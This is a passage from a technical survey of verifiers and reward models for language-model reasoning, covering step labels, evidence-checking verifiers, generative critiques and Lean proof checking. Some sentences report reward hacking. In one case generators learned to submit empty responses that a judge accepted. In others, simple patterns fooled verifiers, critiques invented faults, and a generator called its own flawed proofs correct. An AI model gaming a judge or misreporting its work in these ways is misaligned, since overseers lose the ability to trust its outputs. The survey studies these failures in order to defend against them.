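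Best-of-8 selection also leaves little room for scorers to differ. Majority voting reached 66.2% and coverage (at least one correct solution among the eight) was 74.7%, so a perfect selector could have gained only 8.5 points over voting. On GSM8K, the four scorers in the comparison of labels all scored between 96.9% and 97.0%.

Developers who tune a step scorer on best-of-N may turn it into an outcome scorer without noticing. Zhang and colleagues looked at which step received the lowest score, since that step largely determines both the product and the minimum of the step scores. For four open models, including one trained on Math-Shepherd, the lowest-scoring step was the final one, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Monte Carlo labels encourage this pattern because the last step of a solution with a wrong answer always gets a negative label, even if the completer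 could have recovered from every earlier mistake.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the last score is the right one to use for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, because it is a forecast that already reflects the whole solution. They report that it worked much better than the product or the minimum for these models, but worse for models trained on human or judge labels. The argument is sound, but their detailed results are less clear. For three open models trained on Monte Carlo labels, best-of-8 selection solved 64.1%, 63.9% and 63.1% of problems using the last score, and 64.2%, 64.2% and 64.9% using the product.

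### How many completions should succeed?

Turning the share of successful completions into a hard label requires a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues tested a range of cut-offs on 3 million Monte Carlo examples with eight completions per step. The most lenient, which counts a step as correct if any completion succeeds, gave the best results on both best-of-8 selection and ProcessBench. Performance fell steadily as the cut-off rose.

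This is surprising, because the lenient rule is the one that marked the faulty subtraction in the cup problem as correct. A calculation with invented success rates shows how it can still do better. On the hard problem, the completer succeeds 30% of the time after a correct step and 5% after a wrong one. On the easy problem, the rates are 95% and 40%.

| Problem and rule | Correct steps labelled correct | Wrong steps labelled correct | Difference |
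|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, any of eight succeeds | 94% | 34% | 60 points |
| Hard, at least four succeed | 19% | Under 1% | 19 points |
| Easy, any of eight succeeds | 100% | 98% | 2 points |
| Easy, at least four succeed | 100% | 41% | 59 points |

The difference in the last column, which is the quantity 1 − a − b from the earlier analysis of label errors, determines how much a classifier can learn from the labels. The lenient rule is much better on the hard problem, where the strict rule rejects four fifths of the correct steps, but the strict rule is better on the easy problem, where the lenient rule accepts almost everything. The sweep result therefore suggests that steps like those in the hard problem mattered more in the Qwen team's data.

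Their training procedure may also have favoured a lenient threshold. It discarded every step after the first one labelled negative, so if a strict threshold labelled a correct step negative, all the later steps in that solution were lost from training.

Soft labels use the success rate itself, so they need no cut-off. They performed about as well as hard labels before consensus filtering, but clearly worse after it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a soft label below 1 on a correct step blurs the distinction between correct and incorrect steps, which the scorer is supposed to learn. Once a judge has removed most of the mislabelled steps, the success rate mainly measures how difficult the rest of the problem is.

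This does not show whether 0.2 was a good F1 threshold for ModularQA. Both rules are lenient, and the best setting for each depends on how many good examples a stricter rule would throw away. But one success in eight means that the completer reached the reference answer from that step, while a chain that found the wrong Robinson can still share a word with the reference. Drawing more completions also shows how reliable a step's success rate is, whereas recomputing the F1 gives the same number. Testing the threshold would require the same kind of sweep, with ModularQA's scorer trained at several F1 thresholds and a person or a reliable judge model checking the answers it selects.

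### Steps that repair earlier mistakes

Most process reward models treat a chain as lost after its first error. Newer language models often notice a mistake and correct it, and a scorer that cannot represent this will reject good chains. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* addresses the problem with two probabilities for each step. The break probability α_t is the chance that step t spoils reasoning that was valid until then. The repair probability β_t is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If p_t is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

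p_t = p_{t−1}(1 − α_t) + (1 − p_{t−1})β_t, with p_0 = 1.

Suppose the first step of a chain has a break probability of 0.05, so p_1 = 0.95. The second step contains a likely error, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, and p_2 drops to about 0.20. The third step corrects it, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.7, and p_3 recovers to about 0.75.

Because each value depends on the ones before it, a final-answer label on p_T, the value after the last step, also trains the estimates for earlier steps. The scorer can therefore learn from a few step labels and many final-answer labels together. The paper's 4-billion-parameter model used a fifth of PRM800K and three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. Removing one kind of label at a time gave these results:

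| Labels used in training | Best-of-N accuracy | Beam search accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 58.3 |
| Final-answer labels only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.8 |

Without step labels, best-of-N accuracy fell by 0.2 points and the ProcessBench F1 by 9.6. The Qwen team found the same pattern with a different model and method. Final-answer labels were especially valuable in beam search, where the scores determine which unfinished solutions to continue. Predicting whether a solution will succeed is more useful there than judging its latest step, since a correct step may not lead toward the answer.

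The paper also used several scorers for rewards in reinforcement learning, on problems where every attempt had failed. An ordinary process reward model trained only on step labels left average accuracy at 59.0%, about the same as the untrained model's 59.2%. Standard training on final answers reached 63.0%, and adding the scorer with break and repair probabilities raised this to 65.4%.

Its ProcessBench score of 65.8, from September 2026, is still below the 73.5 and 78.3 that the Qwen team's larger models had reached in January 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model released in 2024, outscored all of these step scorers with 87.9 when Zhang and colleagues prompted it to check the solutions. Even a high score would not be enough to show that a verifier is good. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues from ProcessBench and a later benchmark,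 PRMBench, that step scorers also need tests of soundness, sensitivity and robustness.

### What a guarantee would require

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves what a learned step verifier could achieve under ideal conditions. Suppose a generator gets each step right half the time and a solution takes ten steps. Without a verifier, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If a perfect verifier checks each step, the system can discard a wrong step and try again. With up to ten tries per step, it reaches a correct solution about 99% of the time.

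A real verifier makes two kinds of error. Rejecting a correct step (a completeness error) only means another try, but accepting a wrong one (a soundness error) makes every later step unreliable. Suppose a chain has ten steps, half of all proposed steps are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones. Each accepted step is then correct 90% of the time, and all ten are correct only 35% of the time. If the verifier accepts only 1% of wrong steps, the chance that all ten are correct rises to 90%.

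Balcan and colleagues show that avoiding soundness errors entirely can make learning extremely slow. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate rules, each forbidding a different chain, and only one rule is right. A learner that must never accept a bad chain has to reject every chain that any remaining rule forbids, so it can wrongly reject 1,023 good chains before it finds the right rule. A learner that may accept one bad chain can accept every chain until it makes that mistake, which identifies the right rule.

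Their main result covers a system that returns either a solution or "I don't know". The chance of returning a wrong solution has an upper limit that depends on the verifier's soundness errors, and is zero if the verifier makes none. Completeness errors mostly lead to more "I don't know" answers. The generator needs only a modest chance of writing a correct next step, and the system can combine several generators that are good at different steps.

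The verifier has to learn from chains produced under its own decisions. Records of the generator working with a perfect verifier don't include what the generator writes after a good step is wrongly rejected. Balcan and colleagues construct a case where the generator responds to such a rejection with a hidden mistake that is almost absent from those records. A verifier trained on old chains faces a similar risk when developers use it to steer a generator.

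The theorems assume that at least one rule available to the verifier is always right and that an oracle can identify the first error in a chain. Monte Carlo labels do not provide such an oracle, and no process reward model in use has the theorems' guarantee. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a learned judge of steps can be gamed as easily as a learned judge of outcomes. It cites recent work that takes step labels from formal verification tools instead of people. This removes some labelling errors, but the scorer is still a learned model.

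### What step labels leave out

Step labels record whether each step of a chain is correct, but a valid chain must also answer the question. If the Bangkok chain had stopped after finding that 12.6% of the population lives in the city, its only step would have been correct, and a scorer that multiplies step scores would have rated it highly. No label would have marked the missing subtraction, because only steps that appear in the chain are labeled.

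A chain can also be correct at every step but answer a different question, like the Killgrew chain that left out Catherine. A final-answer label catches both failures whenever they change the answer, which is a good reason to train on both step labels and final-answer labels.

Annotators can catch some of what step labels would otherwise miss if their instructions tell them to, as the ProcessBench instructions did for missing conditions and justifications. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their basic definition ignores whether a chain makes progress, and their result for generators is most relevant when the oracle checks both progress and logic. Progress is harder to judge for a sub-question than for a line of algebra, because a sub-question is neither true nor false and its value may depend on what the paragraph turns out to contain.

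A label also cannot reflect facts the labeller never saw, such as whether the paragraph about wholesale jobs gave the figure as 12.4 or 21.4.

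## Verifiers that read the evidence or write out their own checks

A verifier given the paragraph about wholesale jobs can check whether the figure is 12.4 or 21.4. Developers can also let the verifier reason in writing before it decides, or replace it with a program that checks formal proofs. Each of these three changes catches errors that a chain scorer misses, but requires more resources and leaves other errors undetected.

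### Checking each step against the passages

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) describes a verifier for questions that combine facts from several passages. A language model, the generator, answers one step at a time. A step may take one fact from one passage or draw one conclusion from earlier steps. After each step, the verifier reads the question, the passages and the chain so far. It then names the type of error, if any, explains it and advises the generator what to do next. The generator can retry a rejected step up to three times.

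In one example, the question is whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The generator placed Lake Eden in New York, citing a passage about a community called Eden, but another passage places the lake in Alberta, Canada. SAFE's verifier rejected the step and pointed to the right passage. The generator accepted the step when prompted to check its own work. A scorer without the passages would have had little basis for rejecting it.

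The verifier looks for four kinds of error, in this order:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Procedural | Repeating an earlier step, going off topic, or continuing after finding the answer |
| Attribution | Stating a fact that the passages lack or contradict, overlooking a fact, or skipping a necessary link |
| Logical | Drawing a conclusion that does not follow from earlier steps |
| Final answer | Giving an answer that the chain does not lead to |

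Of the errors the verifier detected, 64.1% were procedural. Many of these can be spotted without reading the passages, such as a step that only repeats that a director is German. But the evidence still matters. When Kwon and colleagues left attribution errors out of the training data, accuracy fell by an average of 2.1 points across three generators, slightly more than the 1.8 points lost when they left out procedural errors.

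#### Training and results

The verifier is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on about 11,500 examples from 5,060 questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b helped create these examples by inserting errors into valid chains. Kwon and colleagues then studied the first verifier's mistakes, such as confusing similar names, and added 848 harder examples. These raised accuracy by 2.9 points, so the inserted errors had not covered everything generators get wrong.

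The SAFE evaluation used 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, another dataset built from Wikipedia. The table gives average accuracy for five generators with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 80.8% | 85.5% | 63.9% | 76.7% |
| The generator checks itself | 78.6% | 83.7% | 63.3% | 75.2% |
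| SAFE | 90.8% | 90.3% | 75.6% | 85.6% |

Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 8.8 points. The gain is 7.3 points when each generator is compared with the better of the other two methods for that generator.

Some of the gain may come from the verifier helping to answer the question, since its advice often includes what to look up next. In a test with three generators, the full verifier gained 11.0 points over no checking, while a version that explained errors without giving advice gained 6.4. Even an explanation can reveal the right fact, as it did for Lake Eden. Stronger generators benefited less. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 3.0 points and GPT-5.4 mini gained 3.3, which is only about ten questions each in these 300-question tests.

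A verifier that reads the passages can also detect when one is missing. Kwon and colleagues removed a necessary passage from each question and trained the verifier to write a search query when the evidence was incomplete. The retrieved passages raised accuracy from 44.9% to 85.8%.

This reading takes more computation than scoring a short chain once. SAFE processed about 48,000 tokens per question, most of them in the verifier. Caching the results for text the models had already read reduced newly processed tokens to about 5,300.

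#### Faulty questions in the benchmarks

To learn to check evidence, a verifier needs training questions whose answers follow from their passages. To find such questions, Kwon and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b convert the relevant passages into simple relations, such as "Mai Masri directed *3000 Nights*", and then search for a path through these relations to the reference answer. The model found no path for 3.1% of the validation questions in HotpotQA, 7.2% in 2WikiMultihopQA and 14.2% in MuSiQue.

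Some of these questions have wrong or unsupported reference answers. One asks for the nationality of the director of *3000 Nights*. The passage calls the director Palestinian, but the reference answer is Lebanon, so a final-answer label would mark a valid chain as negative. Another asks where the composer Erich Wolfgang Korngold died. The passages give only the year of his death, so a chain ending in "Hollywood" would get a positive label without evidence for the place. Adding 5,300 flagged examples to the verifier's training data lowered average accuracy from 85.6% to 83.0%.

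Some of the flagged questions counted in the percentages are sound. One asks for the home city of a newspaper that sponsors a peace initiative. The passages name the newspaper's group and say the paper is based in Karachi, but the method found no path. Kwon and colleagues do not report how often the method flags sound questions. They also excluded flagged questions from the main tests, so SAFE may do worse on unfiltered questions than those results suggest.

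#### Errors that remain

A verifier can misread the evidence even when it has the right passage. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, a small verifier failed to combine information from several sentences in 4.6% of all general-topic examples. SAFE reduces this risk by allowing only one fact from one passage in each fact-finding step. But it cannot detect a false statement in the source, and the generator sometimes fails to follow correct advice.

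Rao and Callison-Burch's verifier wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, which helped it accept a claim about the boiling point of water that a larger verifier had rejected. But it also wrote that 100°C equals 100°F before correctly converting it to 212°F. A verifier, like a generator, can therefore reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### Writing a critique before the verdict

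A discriminative verifier, such as ModularQA's scorer, reads a solution and outputs a number. A generative verifier is a language model that gives its verdict as text, usually after writing a critique. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, introduced a way to train such models. Theirs checks each step and then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over K critiques of the same solution:

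(1/K) Σ pᵢ(Yes).

They usually used K = 32, so that one bad critique would have little effect.

One example is a word problem about Tim, who cancels a $60 cable package. He pays $10 for Netflix and buys a bundle of two other services that normally cost $10 each, at a 20% discount. The solution misses the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16, and calculates Tim's savings as $42 instead of $34. A discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the price of the bundle, found the mistake and scored the solution 0.0015.

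When a 9-billion-parameter verifier of this kind chose among solutions by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Selection also raised the share of MATH problems solved from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier had been trained only on grade-school problems. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues found that generative verifiers did better than discriminative ones on the same solutions.

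Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training critiques, using a reference solution to help it find mistakes. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues kept a critique if its final verdict was right. This is another final-answer label, applied here to the verifier, so a critique that rejects a wrong solution for an invented reason can still enter the training data.

### A second check on the criticisms

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem in a verifier for mathematical proofs. Proofs have no short final answer that a program can compare, so experts scored a sample of generated proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

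The verifier writes down any faults it finds and predicts the score an expert would give. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward in training is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided the response has the right format. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because it omits a case. A verifier that predicts 0.5 because of a sign error that does not exist still gets the full reward.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second verifier, a "meta-verifier", to judge the first one's criticisms. It learned from experts' scores of how well a set of critiques identified real faults and whether those faults justified the predicted score. The researchers multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing the sign error would now earn it little or no reward.

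The meta-verifier's average quality score for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also supplied the training reward, so part of the rise could reflect critiques tailored to its scoring.

#### Rewarding a generator for admitting mistakes

At first, the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found faults. Self-checking had failed in a similar way in the SAFE experiments. Shao and colleagues therefore had the generator write a critique after each proof and rewarded both, weighting the proof 0.76 and the critique 0.24.

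Suppose the verifier gives a proof a score of 0.5. The proof then adds 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38 to the generator's reward. An accurate critique that also gives the proof 0.5 adds 0.24, for a total of 0.62. A critique that gives the proof a perfect score can add at most 0.12, because its score is off by 0.5. The generator therefore earns more by reporting the fault, and still more by fixing it before finishing.

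Shao and colleagues also used repeated checks to label new proofs automatically. The verifier wrote several critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier judged every critique that reported a fault. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed critiques supported, or 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed none. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or left them out. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

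#### What passing 64 checks means

For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 per problem. It used the critiques to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

If each of 64 independent checks finds a particular fault with probability q, they all miss it with probability (1 − q)^64. This is about 0.1% for q = 10%, but 53% for q = 1%. A fault that the model cannot recognise will pass however many times the model checks. Requiring all 64 checks to pass can also reject correct proofs. If each check wrongly criticises a correct proof 5% of the time, the proof has less than a 4% chance of passing.

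Experts judged that the system had fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 in the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Its Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the highest human score of 90. All 20 proofs had passed the 64 checks. This is strong evidence that a learned verifier can guide the search for difficult proofs, but 20 proofs are too few to establish a low rate of false acceptance. Even if all 20 are correct, the true share of accepted proofs that are faulty could be as high as 14%.

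### Comparing the error rates and costs

Gupta and Joshi collected false acceptance and rejection rates for several verifiers. The last column is the ratio t/f from the earlier analysis of accepted chains, which shows how much acceptance raises the odds that a response is correct.

| Verifier and test | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
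| Language model judging MATH-500 answers | 33.6% | 16.2% | 2.5 |
| Weak language model judging medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 9 |
| Weak language model judging science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 5 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a discriminative maths scorer | 2.0% | 39.2% | 30 |

The discriminative scorer accepted very few wrong responses but rejected many correct ones. These rates do not show that it is the better verifier, because the tests differ and its wrong responses were artificially altered solutions, which may have been easier to recognise. A different threshold would also change both of its rates. When Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues compared the two types directly, the generative verifiers selected better solutions. Step scorers also make both kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team trained one on human labels, and it flagged errors in 13.7% of error-free Omni-MATH solutions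 and failed to locate the first error in 70.2% of flawed ones.

Generative verifiers seem easier to fool deliberately. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative verifiers remained robust. In another study, five of ten training runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly because the generator learned to submit empty responses that the judge accepted. Training the judge on known tricks prevented these collapses, but newly discovered tricks still fooled it between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

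Critiques also take a lot of compute. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* notes that writing N solutions and critiquing each one M times requires generating N(1 + M) long texts. With 32 solutions and 32 critiques of each, that is 1,056 texts, while a discriminative verifier needs only the 32 solutions and one quick pass over each. A system could use the saved compute to generate more candidates.

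Training a lighter model to imitate a compute-heavy verifier can save much of the computation. Weaver normally uses more than 30 verifiers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), a distilled version kept most of Weaver's improvement with 97.3% less computation. Verification can also reduce the computation needed for generation. Zhou and colleagues found that, on easier problems, a small generator with a verifier could use less total computation than a larger generator and come close to its accuracy.

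### Replacing the learned verifier with a proof checker

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every inference against fixed logical rules, so a proof containing the step 24 − 5 = 18 fails however convincing the rest of the argument is.

The kernel checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person or a language model has to check that the statement means the same thing as the original question. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural way to write it in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Setting all three to 0 satisfies the equation, so the formal statement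 is false and cannot be proved, even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

A more serious mistake is to make the formal statement easier to prove than the intended one, because Lean will then accept a correct proof of the wrong claim. One AI system's solution to a problem from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős proved a weaker version than he had intended. This is the formal equivalent of leaving Catherine out of the Killgrew chain.

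#### The 2026 audit of formal benchmarks

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mistakes in five widely used sets of Lean problems. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of these sets, about 10,000 problems in total, and found 4,833 possible faults. For 398 of these, a program proved that the problem was defective, for example because it was impossible or trivial. The counts are not error rates, since the versions overlap and many of the other findings are only warnings.

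| Kind of fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory conditions | A statement requires that a sequence has no shorter period, but 0 always counts as a period | Any conclusion follows, so the proof is trivial |
| Unexpected arithmetic | For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 | The statement changes meaning |
| Missing part | A problem also asks when two sides of an inequality are equal, but the formal version omits this | The task becomes easier |
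| Error in the source | A textbook-style formula swaps two variables | The statement is false |

These faults can distort a benchmark score in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that had been impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of them before the corrections. Afterwards, one solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

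Using a model to check the translation brings back the problems of learned verifiers. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches in a set of 92 problems, but only 24% of its warnings were right. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement that passed a translation check even though its conditions contradicted each other. One mechanical test for contradictory conditions replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one. If the same proof still works, the conditions are probably contradictory. This test cannot detect a consistent statement that expresses the wrong idea.

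Experts can close the gap for important results by reviewing the statement. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that a 17-million-line proof was valid and that it proved the expert-reviewed statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Such review is not yet routine. According to Xena, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and the code for about 38 of them did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

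The software around a proof can also fail. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an old Lean bug that let at least three invalid proofs by an AI system appear successful without normal kernel verification. Language models also helped people find several bugs in proof checkers in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the response, which included many independent checkers and some that have been formally proved correct. This makes an undetected checking error much less likely, but it does not help if the statement being proved was badly chosen.

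### Why questions about text are harder to formalise

Formal checking works best when a problem already defines its terms. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a set of applied mathematics problems in Lean, favours precise claims about explicit mathematical objects and leaves out tasks that require description or open-ended explanation. Even textbook mathematics requires interpretation. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from university textbooks and marked 18 as either false as written or missing context. The others may have several equally faithful translations into Lean, so a program cannot check a translation just by comparing it with one reference version.

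When a question is about a paragraph, most of the difficulty comes before the formal reasoning starts. Lean could prove that 100 − 12.4 = 87.6, but ModularQA's calculator already gets the subtraction right. The system still has to establish that 12.4 is the percentage of jobs in wholesale. If a language model misread the paragraph and supplied 21.4, Lean would also prove that 100 − 21.4 = 78.6. Someone would also have to define "rebound" before a program could check the answer to the question about how long the services sector took to rebound.

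SAFE's method for finding faulty questions moves towards formal checking by turning passages into simple relations, but this translation can easily fail. For example, one question asked which of two films had the older director. The passages named the directors and said they were born in 1930 and 1946, but the method still flagged the question as unverifiable.
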